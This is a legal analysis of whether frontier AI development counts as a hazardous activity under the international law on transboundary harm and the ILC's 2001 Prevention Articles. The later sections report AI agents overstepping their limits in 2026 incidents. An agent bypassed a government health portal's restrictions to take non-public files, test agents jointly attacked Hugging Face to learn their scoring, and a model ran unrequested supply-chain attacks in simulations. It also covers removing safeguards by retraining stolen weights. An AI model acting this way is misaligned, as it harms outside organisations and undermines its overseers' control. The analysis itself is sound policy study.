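# Is frontier AI development a hazardous activity under the international law on transboundary harm?

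## What are the no-harm rule and the 2001 Prevention Articles?

The no-harm rule requires a state to take care that activities on its territory, or otherwise under its control, do not cause significant harm in other states. It is part of customary international law, the unwritten law that grows out of what governments do in the belief that the law requires it. The fullest written account of what the rule requires is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), or Prevention Articles. The Commission is a body of legal experts whom the United Nations General Assembly elects to write down international law and propose additions to it. Its members had physical dangers in mind, and their examples include oil refineries, stores of explosives and a reservoir weakened by an earthquake.

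It is much less clear whether the same law applies to the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Such a model is a very large set of numbers in a computer file. Someone may copy the file and use it to do damage in a country that had no say in making the model, or the model may itself act outside the limits its developer set. The law that would have to deal with these risks comes from older disputes, and lawyers usually start with one about smoke.

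### The Trail Smelter

A Canadian company smelted lead and zinc at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles in a straight line from the United States border. According to the arbitral award, *Trail smelter case* (1941), the company built two 409-foot stacks in 1925 and 1927, and its sulphur emissions roughly doubled, from about 4,700 tons a month in 1924 to nearly 10,000 in 1930. The sulphur dioxide drifted down the Columbia River valley into Washington State and damaged farmland and forest.

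A farmer named J. H. Stroh made the first formal complaint in 1926. The company investigated, found that its fumes were doing damage, and paid a number of farmers. The settlements stopped in 1928, about the time the farmers formed an association whose members could not settle without its board's consent. By then the two governments had taken up the matter. A joint commission assessed the damage done before 1932 at $350,000, but in 1933 the United States complained that the fumes were still doing harm. In 1935 the two countries signed a convention under which Canada would pay the $350,000 and three arbitrators would decide whether the smelter had done more damage since the start of 1932, whether it had to stop causing damage, and what controls it should operate under.

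In 1938 the tribunal found further damage and awarded another $78,000. It did not yet know enough about how the fumes travelled to set permanent controls, so it ordered a trial period. Two scientists could set up recording stations, demand regular reports from the smelter and direct how it ran, while others studied the weather in the valley. In its final award of 1941 the tribunal found no damage since October 1937, but it still imposed permanent controls on the smelter because damage might return without them.

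It also stated the principle for which lawyers still cite the case. As the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) reproduces the passage, "no State has the right to use or permit the use of its territory" so as to cause injury by fumes in another state, or to property or people there. The principle applies only if the case is "of serious consequence" and there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. The arbitrators had found very similar language in a United States Supreme Court decision on a dispute between New York and New Jersey over the pollution of New York Bay. They had little else to draw on, since they knew of no earlier decision by an international tribunal on air or water pollution.

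The smelter belonged to a private company, but the tribunal held Canada responsible under international law for the smelter's conduct and required the Canadian government to make it comply. The ruling is useful for AI because it shows that a government can owe the duty for a plant it neither owns nor runs.

The award is a narrower precedent than its fame suggests, though. Canada had already accepted responsibility for the damage in the 1935 convention, and it did not dispute the general principle. The convention also required the arbitrators to apply American law alongside international law, and the principle they stated refers specifically to fumes.

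### From Stockholm to the Prevention Articles

Governments later restated the idea in general terms in two declarations, from conferences in Stockholm in June 1972 and Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. Handl (2012), in *Declaration of the United Nations Conference on the Human Environment (Stockholm Declaration)*, describes these as the first and second global environmental conferences. Under Principle 21 of the Stockholm Declaration, states have a sovereign right to exploit their own resources and a responsibility to ensure that activities within their jurisdiction or control "do not cause damage to ..." or of areas outside any state's jurisdiction, such as the high seas. Principle 2 of the Rio Declaration repeats the rule.

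Neither declaration is a treaty, but the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, confirmed in 1996 that the duty is part of international law. Unlike the Trail award, Principle 21 covers any kind of activity and omits the words about serious consequence. But it protects "the environment", which an attack on a foreign hospital's computers does not damage in any ordinary sense. How far customary international law extends beyond the environment is disputed.

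Meanwhile, in 1973, the Assembly recommended a separate study of liability for the harmful results of activities that are not themselves wrongful, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)*. The Commission took the topic on in 1978. *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Pemmaraju, 2023) explains that the Commission's older project, on state responsibility, dealt with what follows when a state breaks international law. It did not adequately cover lawful and even careful conduct that still injures people across a border, as running a nuclear plant might. Robert Quentin-Baxter, the first Special Rapporteur (the member who prepares the drafts on a topic), wanted rules that would regulate dangerous activities without banning them.

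The work took 23 years, largely because governments could not agree on who should pay. They also argued about knowledge. Pemmaraju recalls the gas disaster at Bhopal, where a company with its headquarters in the United States controlled a chemical plant in India, and the worry of developing countries that they would have to answer for risks which they had no means of judging. The Special Rapporteur of the time, Julio Barbosa, proposed in 1989 to bind the host state only where it "knew or had means of knowing" of the danger. He later turned this round, so that the draft presumed such knowledge unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the developing countries objected again. (A ministry that has to supervise an AI developer faces some of the same difficulty, since the developer knows its model far better than the ministry does.)

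In 1997 the Commission split the topic and took up prevention first. Pemmaraju became Special Rapporteur that year, and the Commission adopted 19 articles on prevention in 2001. In 2006 it adopted principles on who bears the loss after harm occurs.

The Commission recommended to the General Assembly that the 2001 text become a treaty, but the Assembly did not take that step. According to the United Nations' summary, it expressed its appreciation and asked the Commission to proceed with its work on liability. Pemmaraju writes that it "took note" of the draft. The UN General Assembly's *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities* (2007) welcomed the completion of both the prevention and liability texts, and its report of the same title (2022) shows the item still on the agenda. The Commission's web page, *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*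 (2015), lists "None" under treaties that states have concluded on the basis of its drafts. The Institut de Droit International (2025), a learned society of international lawyers, still called the text "Draft Articles" in a resolution.

The Prevention Articles are therefore not binding in themselves. Each provision binds states only so far as it reflects customary law, which has to be checked separately for each one because the Commission's mandate covers both codifying existing law and "progressive development", which means proposing new law. Pemmaraju thinks the core of the Articles is now customary law because courts have confirmed the duty of care, the need for prior authorisation after a risk assessment, and the duty to cooperate with the states at risk. He is not a neutral source, since he drafted the text, and the judgments he relies on concern rivers, roads and the seabed. His reading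 seems sound on those subjects. A government with a complaint about AI would have to base its claim on customary law and cite the Articles as evidence of it, and its opponent could reply that customary law has never extended to AI.

### Due diligence

Article 3 puts the central duty on the state of origin, meaning the state where the activity takes place or which otherwise has jurisdiction or control over it. That state must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant transboundary harm, or at any event to minimise the risk. In the Commentary it published to explain each article, the International Law Commission calls this a duty of due diligence, or reasonable care. A state with good laws and serious enforcement does not breach the duty if an accident happens anyway, but a state that never checked for risks may well have breached it.

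The Commission draws on the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872 to explain how much care is reasonable. A British yard had built the *Alabama*, a warship that the Confederacy used against American merchant shipping. Britain argued for "such care as Governments ordinarily employ in their domestic concerns", while the United States argued for diligence in proportion to the magnitude of the matter. The arbitrators leaned towards the American definition and criticised the British case for overlooking a neutral state's obligation to amend insufficient laws. A government therefore cannot easily plead that its own statutes gave it no power over a shipyard or, presumably, an AI laboratory.

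A more recent example is the Sandoz accident of 1986, which polluted the Rhine. The Swiss government acknowledged its own lack of due diligence, because it had not adequately regulated its pharmaceutical industry.

A neighbouring state cannot insist on absolute safety. The Trail arbitrators described a Swiss case in which the canton of Soleure went to court over a shooting range in neighbouring Argovia that endangered Soleure's territory. The court stopped the shooting but later allowed it to resume, subject to improvements. It accepted that some danger would remain and thought Soleure's demand for the removal of all danger went too far.

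Between these limits, the standard rises with the danger. It is much higher for an ultrahazardous activity, the Commission's term for one that will rarely cause harm but whose harm would be grave. The standard applies only if the state knew or should have known of the risk, and the state has a continuing duty to find out which activities on its territory carry such a risk. A poor state need not have the same apparatus as a rich one, but its poverty does not excuse it altogether. Precautions that were once adequate may become inadequate, so a state has to keep up with technology and science.

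### Models, weights and three routes to harm

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. To train one, a developer uses computers to feed an enormous quantity of text and other data through a program and gradually adjust billions of numbers inside it, until the program does well at writing, programming or other tasks the developer chooses. The finished numbers, called weights, hold nearly everything the training produces. Training may take thousands of specialised chips and several months.

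The weights of a large model fill hundreds of gigabytes or more, so they are hard to move unnoticed but easy to store. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware, bought or rented, can run the model without the developer, who cannot switch the copy off or see what it is doing. Some of the developer's safeguards, such as account checks and filters on user requests, are separate from the weights and are not copied with them. The copy keeps the model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can weaken or remove it.

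Frontier AI development could lead to harm in another country in three ways. The first is theft and misuse, in which someone copies the weights without permission and that person or someone else uses them to do harm abroad. The second is deliberate publication, in which the developer puts the weights on the internet for anyone to download, as a number of companies do, and others use them to cause harm. The third is unauthorised model action, in which a model with access to tools and a network exceeds its permitted limits during training, testing or internal use and affects computer systems abroad. This can happen even if the weights stay on the developer's premises.

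The routes differ in whose choices lead from the developer's work to the injury. Someone who steals the weights acts against the developer's wishes. A developer that publishes the weights chooses to release them, but doesn't choose what others then do with them. An unauthorised action by a model may involve no outsider, which makes it the most similar of the three to an industrial accident.

A hypothetical case can help test the law. A company in State A trains a frontier model. A criminal group steals a copy of the weights and uses the model to disable hospitals in State B. State A's government neither wanted the theft or the attack nor took part in them. State B wants to know whether State A owed it a duty to take precautions before the theft.

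Frontier AI development somewhat resembles the Trail Smelter case, in that a private company's work in one country can harm people in another. But the link between the activity and the harm was more direct at Trail, where the wind alone carried the smelter's fumes to the crops.

### The four criteria

State B would first have to show that the company's work is the kind of activity to which the Prevention Articles apply. Article 1, read together with the definitions in Article 2, sets four criteria:

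1. International law does not prohibit the activity.
2. Someone plans it or carries it out in the territory of a state, or otherwise under that state's jurisdiction or control.
3. It involves a risk of causing significant harm in another state.
4. That harm would come through the activity's "physical consequences".

The Articles do not list the industries they cover. The Commission rejected suggestions to annex a list, partly because fast-moving technology would soon make it outdated and partly because an activity's risk usually depends on how and where people carry it out. The absence of AI from the 2001 text therefore doesn't show whether the Articles cover it.

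The company in State A easily meets the first criterion because no treaty forbids it to train a general-purpose model. The Commission excluded prohibited activities from the articles to keep the topic separate from state responsibility and to let a state at risk demand precautions without having to prove that the activity is unlawful. State B can therefore accept that State A's AI industry is legal and still ask what State A did to make it safe, but it cannot veto the industry.

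The second criterion is easier still, because the Commission treats territory as "conclusive evidence of jurisdiction". If the company trains and stores its model in State A, then State A is the state of origin, even if the shareholders or parent company are foreign, because territorial jurisdiction prevails where several states have a claim. The Commission's main exception is a foreign ship passing through coastal waters, where the duties fall on the flag state. Where states have concurrent jurisdiction over an activity, the Commission expects each of them to comply, and to do so jointly when appropriate. If a developer kept its staff in State A and rented its computers in State C, both states would therefore seem to be responsible.

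The third criterion requires more proof. "Harm" means harm to persons, property or the environment, so injured patients count, and the two states need not share a border. It would be harder for State B to show that the risk from frontier AI development falls within the range Article 2 covers, from a high probability of significant harm to a low probability of disastrous harm.

Sulphur dioxide meets the fourth criterion because the gas itself crosses the border and burns the leaves. A stolen model crosses as data, if it crosses at all, and the hospitals in State B stop working because criminals use the model. State A's lawyers would probably argue first that this harm does not meet the criterion.

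## Does frontier AI development carry a large enough risk of harm abroad?

The third criterion concerns risk, so the work in State A could meet it before any hospitals in State B stopped working. State B would have to show that the work could hurt people abroad and that the risk fell within the range in Article 2(a), which runs from a high probability of significant harm to a low probability of disastrous harm.

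The International Law Commission borrowed the approach from a 1990 code of conduct on accidental pollution of rivers and lakes that cross borders. The code defined risk as the combined effect of an undesirable event's probability and its magnitude. A factory that was certain to send a faint smell across the border would fall outside the Articles, because the harm would be too small. So would an activity with a very low probability of causing harm that was no worse than significant. The graver the possible harm, the smaller the probability that State B has to show. The Commission used the word "includes" before the two ends of the range to show that the definition covers a spectrum, so a moderate chance of serious harm should count too. It gave no figures for the spectrum.

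The Commission admits that "significant" is ambiguous. Significant harm is more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial. It must have a real detrimental effect on something like human health, industry or property, and that effect must be measurable by factual and objective standards. If an attack forced a hospital in State B to cancel operations, the harm would surely qualify. Probing the hospital's website without disrupting its service would be detectable but probably not significant.

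Whether harm is significant is mostly a question of fact, though the Commission accepts that it also involves a value judgement, which can change. Its example is a natural resource that people come to value only later. People may similarly be starting to place more value on confidential data.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone steals the weights of State A's frontier model, and a 5% chance that whoever has them then uses them for a grave attack abroad that kills 10,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 5 a year.

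The developer would cause an average of five deaths a year, but in 1,999 years out of 2,000 nobody would die, and in the remaining year 10,000 people would. A factory whose fumes reliably killed five people abroad every year would have the same average. The factory would fall at the "high probability of significant harm" end of Article 2(a), and the developer at the "low probability of disastrous harm" end. If the Commission had set the threshold by average harm alone, it would not distinguish between the two.

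The example is also too simple, because it includes only one bad outcome. Many thefts might end with the thief using the model for ordinary office work. Others might lead to fraud or a few days' disruption at a hospital, and a very few to mass death. Anyone applying Article 2(a) has to consider the whole range, since a fairly likely hospital disruption could meet the threshold even if mass death were almost impossible.

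The result is also very sensitive to the inputs:

| Invented case | Yearly chance of a leak | Chance of grave misuse after a leak | Deaths in an attack | Yearly chance of an attack | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 1% | 5% | 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 5 |
| Leak ten times less likely | 0.1% | 5% | 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.5 |
| Misuse ten times less likely | 1% | 0.5% | 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.5 |
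| Death toll ten times smaller | 1% | 5% | 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.5 |
| All three ten times smaller | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 0.005 |

If any one of the three inputs is ten times smaller, the average falls to half a death a year. If all three are ten times smaller, it falls to one death every 200 years. Reasonable people could easily disagree by a factor of ten about each input, so they could agree on the law and still differ by a factor of a thousand about the risk.

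Nuclear power gives a rough comparison for judging whether a 1 in 200,000 chance is large enough to matter. According to Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, the United States regulator requires operators to show that the chance of damage to a reactor's core is below 1 in 10,000 a year, and the chance of a large release of radioactivity below 1 in a million. The Commission gives the nuclear field as an example of ultrahazardous activity, and nothing suggests that a reactor stops being ultrahazardous by meeting its national safety limits. If a one-in-a-million chance of a large release still counts, then a chance five times higher of killing 1,000 people abroad probably does too.

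The comparison is weak, though, because a large release would not necessarily kill 1,000 people. Engineers also have decades of records on how pumps and valves fail, but nobody has a comparable record of what thieves do with frontier models.

State A may also have more than one developer. If ten companies each independently posed the starting risk, the yearly chance of an attack would be about 1 in 200. The Commission considers that risk depends on how and where people carry out an activity, which suggests judging each developer separately. But State B would face the combined risk, and the Articles don't address whether a government may ignore that total because each developer's share is small.

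### What an informed observer should have known

A court would assess risk by what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known at the time of the activity. The Commission points out that harm does not prove there was a risk if no such observer was or could have been aware of one beforehand. An activity may also involve a risk even though the people running it underestimated the danger or were unaware of it. A developer's sincere belief that its model is safe therefore doesn't settle whether there is a risk.

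It is less clear whether this observer knows about unpublished test results. A developer may test a model for months before publishing anything, and may never publish some results. If the observer knew only what was public, State A could avoid its duty by allowing its companies to keep quiet. The words "ought to have had" in the Commentary suggest that the observer also knows what a careful government would have found out by asking. That reading fits State A's continuing duty to identify risky activities, although the Commission did not discuss secret test results.

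The answer can also change over time. The Commission gives the examples of a reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake and of scientific discoveries that reveal an inherent weakness in a structure or material. Similarly, a stored copy of a model's weights that posed little risk when the model was trained may later pose more, even though the file is unchanged, if someone discovers a better way to retrain the model or connect it to other tools. The risk may also fall if hospitals and banks acquire better defences.

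By mid-2026, governments were warning about the misuse of AI. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), dated 22 June, summarises a joint warning by the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence partners (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). The agencies warned that AI was rapidly increasing the scale and speed of cyber threats, and that assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date in months. After that, a government in State A could hardly call AI-assisted attacks unforeseeable.

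However, the warning was about attackers who use AI, so it gives less support to the claim that governments should have foreseen a model exceeding its limits without an attacker's involvement. The directorate's cyber centre has also published an alert on that subject, *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*. Misalignment means that a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend.

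### What frontier models can do

The evidence of dangerous ability is strongest for attacks on computers. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, grades its own models by the danger they could pose. In February 2026, as a precaution, it treated a model as "High" for cyber risk at launch for the first time (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). On 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level (*Path to Astra*, 2026). These grades make it difficult for the company, or a government that reads its publications, to argue that nobody knew of the danger. However, they are the company's judgement of its own product, and they describe ability rather than the chance that anyone will be hurt.

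The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Astra before release in a full simulation, with OpenAI's filters for cyber requests switched off. In some runs, the model carried out a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they get from a supplier. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the assignment. The Next Web reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that this happened in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

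Switching off the filters makes the test more like a theft, because a stolen copy of the weights would come without them. The result also bears on unauthorised model action, because the model departed from its task on its own to carry out the attack. But a model that succeeds in a simulation might still fail against a real network with people watching it. The 29.2% figure also can't be used as the second input in the worked example, because that input is the chance that a thief chooses to attack.

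Biology matters more for the largest death tolls, but the evidence there is weaker. In a randomised laboratory trial published in February 2026, some of the 153 novices had help from AI models and the others had only the internet. The full set of tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with AI help and 6.6% of the others, which was not a statistically significant difference. If the groups were about equal in size, these percentages represent roughly four and five people.

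The trial had so few successes that it could have missed a real effect in either direction. It also used models from mid-2025, so it is poor evidence about the models of late 2026. It does count against the confident claim that any beginner with a chatbot can already do this work.

People with training and money may gain more from AI than beginners do. Anthropic, another leading developer, wrote in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic has also disclosed that people used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Anthropic said it banned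 and reported those accounts, but it could not do the same to someone running a stolen copy of a model.

This evidence supports a low but real probability of very grave harm, though not a specific figure. A state arguing that the risk is negligible could point to the biology trial and to the lack of any mass-casualty attack so far. State B would reply that the Articles require only a low probability when the potential harm is disastrous. For the most capable models, State B's argument seems stronger on the present evidence, though much more clearly for damage to computer systems than for mass death.

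### Have thieves taken the weights of a frontier model?

By December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft or leak of a frontier model's weights. That is only partly reassuring, because a careful thief would try to leave no trace and a company might not announce a theft it discovered.

The indirect evidence mostly concerns OpenAI. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that five people familiar with the company said staff had warned its leaders for years about lax security. Some of them argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about its technology fairly easily.

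In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The charge is unproven and concerns conversations, not model weights. OpenAI says it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in security. A person familiar with the matter said the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August.

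Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic, went further, saying on a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies were already inside the two companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. He may know something about how they vet staff, but this is his opinion, and a spy inside a company would still have to obtain a copy of its model weights. This evidence doesn't turn the invented 1% into an estimate, but it does make a figure close to zero hard to defend.

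If a developer deliberately publishes a model, the first input in the worked example becomes 1. With the other invented figures unchanged, the expected toll would be 0.05 × 10,000 = 500 deaths over the life of the release. The true chance of misuse might be higher than after a theft, because far more people would have the model. CBS News quotes Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, as saying the safeguards on such models are "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them.

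Publication also helps defenders. More than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, argued in a July 2026 letter that defenders of computer systems need models as capable as those attackers use. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but urged governments not to ban publication.

If openly available models do improve defences, they lower the probability or size of the harm, and the calculation under Article 2(a) should include that effect. They also matter to the case about theft, because an attacker who can already download a model almost as good as State A's gains only the difference in capability by stealing State A's model. The Chinese company Moonshot describes its open-weight Kimi K3 as behind the best American models overall but at frontier level in some categories, so the difference may be small for some attacks.

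### Models that reached outside systems in 2026

There is much better evidence of unauthorised model action than of theft, because it happened several times in 2026. The clearest cross-border case began early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in most reports). OpenAI was using an internal agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools, to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what followed, using documents that the Australian government tabled in parliament.

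The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent bypassed the restrictions and retrieved both public and non-public files.

OpenAI did not notice the intrusion at the time. Its security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, twelve weeks after the intrusion, OpenAI emailed an address where the public can report security problems. The responsible agency first saw the message a day and a half later, and news of the breach took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

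The OpenAI agent's hack of an Australian government health portal did little harm. The portal held aggregated statistics on health care use and no individual medical claims, bank details or patient histories, Defence Minister Richard Marles said in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Marles called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* and described the agent's contact with three other Australian websites as entirely normal.

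The intrusion probably did not cause significant harm in the Commission's sense. It was certainly detectable, but any real detrimental effect would have to come from the cost of the investigation and repairs, or from the exposure of non-public files that contained little of value. Australia could argue that such costs are measurable, but its ministers' own public assessment would make that argument awkward.

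The case is more useful as evidence of risk. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in November that its direct implications were minor but that there might be more serious ones in other areas. The agent was not acting out of hostility to Australia and was apparently only trying to get figures for its task. An agent working on another task could interfere with a hospital's live systems for the same kind of reason. However, this intrusion did not disable the portal or destroy its data, and it is speculative to infer a risk of injury to patients from an agent reading statistics.

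The other major incident took place over the weekend of 11 July. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems, and that OpenAI revealed days later that its own models were responsible. According to *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026), the models had broken out of a testing environment, in what OpenAI called an "unprecedented cyber incident".

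METR, an organisation that tests AI models, examined the episode in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face that the models were its own, according to a report covered in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* (James, 2026).

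Hugging Face and OpenAI both have their headquarters in the United States, so the attack is weaker evidence of cross-border harm than the Medicare intrusion. But the agents, as far as anyone knows, did not check the victim's nationality, and they could have attacked a foreign company in the same way.

Other developers have had similar incidents. Three of Anthropic's models got into the systems of real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Cyprus Mail reports that Google and Meta have also disclosed cases of their agents accessing external systems.

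These incidents put unauthorised model action nearer the high-probability end of Article 2(a), while theft is nearer the end for low-probability but disastrous harm. Someone may well be able to show a high probability that a large developer's agents will enter a foreign system without permission in a given year. It is less certain that the harm will be significant. The Articles concern the risk of the activity as a whole, and a company that carries out billions of runs can expect even very rare failures to happen. OpenAI could answer that a few intrusions among billions of runs is a tiny failure rate, but that rate measures only the risk of a single run.

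The incidents also change what an informed observer ought to know. On 18 June a government could reasonably have said that the risk of a research agent breaking into a foreign health portal was only theoretical. Since September that risk has been known, so a government would have to explain what it had done about it.

### How governments responded

As of December 2026, no government has publicly called either the Medicare or the Hugging Face intrusion a breach of international law by the United States. Albanese conveyed Australia's "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive and complained about the company's delay. He announced an inquiry that would examine whether Australia could bring criminal charges against OpenAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). The Australian Federal Police later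 said they had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by its agencies. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that breach their safety obligations or fail to report incidents quickly.

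The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. This resembles due diligence under the Prevention Articles, except that it would directly bind the company rather than the government of the country where the company works.

Australia's silence about the United States is weak evidence of what the law requires, because the harm was minor and the United States is a close ally. Australian technology rules were also already causing friction with Washington, according to Cyprus Mail. A government in that position has good reasons to deal with the company instead, whatever its lawyers think about the home state's duty. Still, the silence means State B would have no recent example to cite.

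### When does the risk begin?

State A has to act before the harm occurs, so it matters when the risk from a model becomes large enough. Since the Articles also cover activities still being planned, a government may have to consider the risk before training starts.

The dispute over solar geoengineering raises the same question. Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, for example by spraying fine particles from aeroplanes high in the atmosphere, but it could also disrupt the monsoon or damage the ozone layer. Sulyok (2025), in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, argues that the customary duty of prevention already limits what states may do with it, even though no country has deployed it and no treaty covers it. She thinks a state can breach the duty by creating a foreseeable risk of significant harm, before anyone is hurt.

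Sulyok sets out three readings of that duty. Under the strictest, states must give up a technology unless they are certain it will not harm other states. A more moderate reading allows development under legal safeguards, such as a prior assessment of the effects and full disclosure. Under the weakest, states may go ahead and need only reduce and deal with the side effects. She rejects the weakest reading because it would leave the duty with almost no preventive force, and she finds strong arguments for reading it as a bar to deployment.

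She also concedes that no court had yet found a breach of the preventive side of the duty where no material harm had occurred. She considers it unsettled whether research requires the same level of care as deployment.

Sulyok's case for prohibition applies only partly to AI. It rests largely on the fact that spraying particles would affect other countries even if everything went to plan. A frontier model that stays where it should and does what its developer intends may harm nobody abroad. The moderate reading therefore suits AI better, and Sulyok cites the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI as an example of it.

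AI may be the stronger case for an early duty, though. A developer that trains or tests an agent with internet access can affect foreign systems before it has a product to sell, as OpenAI did in Australia, whereas a computer simulation of spraying has no effect on the sky over other countries.

The risk begins at a different time for each route to harm. A capable model can act without authorisation as soon as it has tools and an outside connection, which may be during training. Stolen weights are of little use at the very start of training, when the model can do almost nothing, but they become more valuable as training proceeds and remain so for as long as anyone keeps a copy. Deliberately publishing the weights creates its main risk on the day of release. The developer can't recall the copies, so a government that wants to prevent the harm has to examine the model beforehand.

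State A would therefore be unwise to assume that its duty begins at release. By then, a thief could already have copied the weights, and an agent like the one in the Medicare case could already have been at work. State B would still find it much easier to persuade a court after an attack than before one, because no court has enforced the duty on the basis of risk alone.

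## Would harm from escaped weights count as a physical consequence?

Even after an attack, State B would have to show that the harm came about through the "physical consequences" of the developer's work in State A. This is the hardest of the four criteria for State B to meet. If it can't show this, the Prevention Articles don't apply, however grave the harm, and it has to look for a duty elsewhere in international law.

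The Articles do not define "physical consequences". The Commission explained the phrase in two short paragraphs (16 and 17) of its Commentary to Article 1, and the two states would mostly argue about how to read them.

### Paragraphs 16 and 17

Government policies often harm people abroad without any smoke or floodwater crossing the border. If a central bank raises interest rates, a factory in the next country may close because it can no longer afford its loans. The International Law Commission wanted to keep its topic manageable, so in paragraph 16 it excluded harm from state policies "in monetary, socio-economic or similar fields". It thought the most effective way to do this was to require physical consequences across the border "which, in turn, result in significant harm".

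The words "in turn" place the physical consequence before the harm. At Trail, the drifting gas was the physical consequence and the damaged crops were the harm. State B has to identify something physical between the model's training and the injury to its own patients.

Paragraph 17 is more demanding. It requires a physical link between the activity and its effects abroad, and the Commission meant a link "of a very specific type", in which the consequence arises, or may arise, out of the very nature of the activity. The Commission concluded that the activity must itself have a physical quality and that the consequences must flow from that quality.

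The Commission's example is a stockpile of weapons. Storing shells near a border does not necessarily lead to their use in war, so the Commission did not treat such use as a consequence of the stockpiling. But the shells could explode by accident because of what they are made of. The store therefore carries "an inherent risk of disastrous misadventure", which the state has to guard against. Only harm from such an accident would meet the test, even if firing the shells in a war would kill the same people.

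A file of weights is not explosive, and a disk that holds the most dangerous model in the world is no more hazardous to the people near it than any other disk.

### The origin of the test

The wording goes back to Robert Quentin-Baxter's fifth and last report as Special Rapporteur, which the International Law Commission (1984) published in its *Yearbook*. He started from the fact that natural forces cross political borders. Water flows downhill, and the prevailing winds carry polluted air around the globe. He also listed sea currents, light, sound and radio waves, explosive and radioactive forces, fire, disease, and the exhaustion of a renewable natural resource. He thought these accounted for most of the activities that states had so far needed to regulate internationally, so the test began partly as a description of existing treaties.

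Quentin-Baxter then described the link in nearly the same words as paragraph 17 of the 2001 Commentary, but with two extra conditions. The consequence had to arise "in response to a natural law" and to flow from the activity's physical quality, "not from an intervening policy decision". He illustrated this with the stockpile.

Quentin-Baxter treated a physical consequence and its effect on people as separate elements of the topic. For example, a change in a river's level is a physical consequence, which may then affect farmers downstream. In the Lake Lanoux arbitration, France planned to take water that would have flowed to Spain and replace it with water of equal quantity and quality. The plan involved a physical change inside France but hardly any effect on Spain's use of the river. The words "in turn" in paragraph 16 preserve this distinction.

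The International Law Commission discussed his draft in June 1984, according to its *Summary record of the 1849th meeting* (1984). Paul Reuter considered leaving out purely human matters, because they belonged to economics or morals and many rules already governed them. He thought the subject was mainly about situations created by advanced technology, which combined human intervention with something apparently beyond human control. That is a fair description of an AI agent that breaks out of its test environment, although Reuter was obviously thinking of other technologies.

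Sir Ian Sinclair told the same meeting that scientists and engineers were rapidly outstripping the regulatory methods available to politicians. He had at first worried that the topic had almost no limits, but he was partly reassured that the rules would be triggered by "identifiable or foreseeable physical consequences". So even a member plainly concerned about new technology relied on the physical limit to make the subject workable.

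The test changed little over the next 14 years. The International Law Commission's *Report of the Working Group on International Liability for Injurious Consequences* (1996) repeated both of Quentin-Baxter's extra conditions, next to the explanation about monetary and socio-economic policy. The draft that the International Law Commission (1998) adopted on first reading kept all of this. But the final text of 2001 dropped the references to a natural law and to an intervening policy decision.

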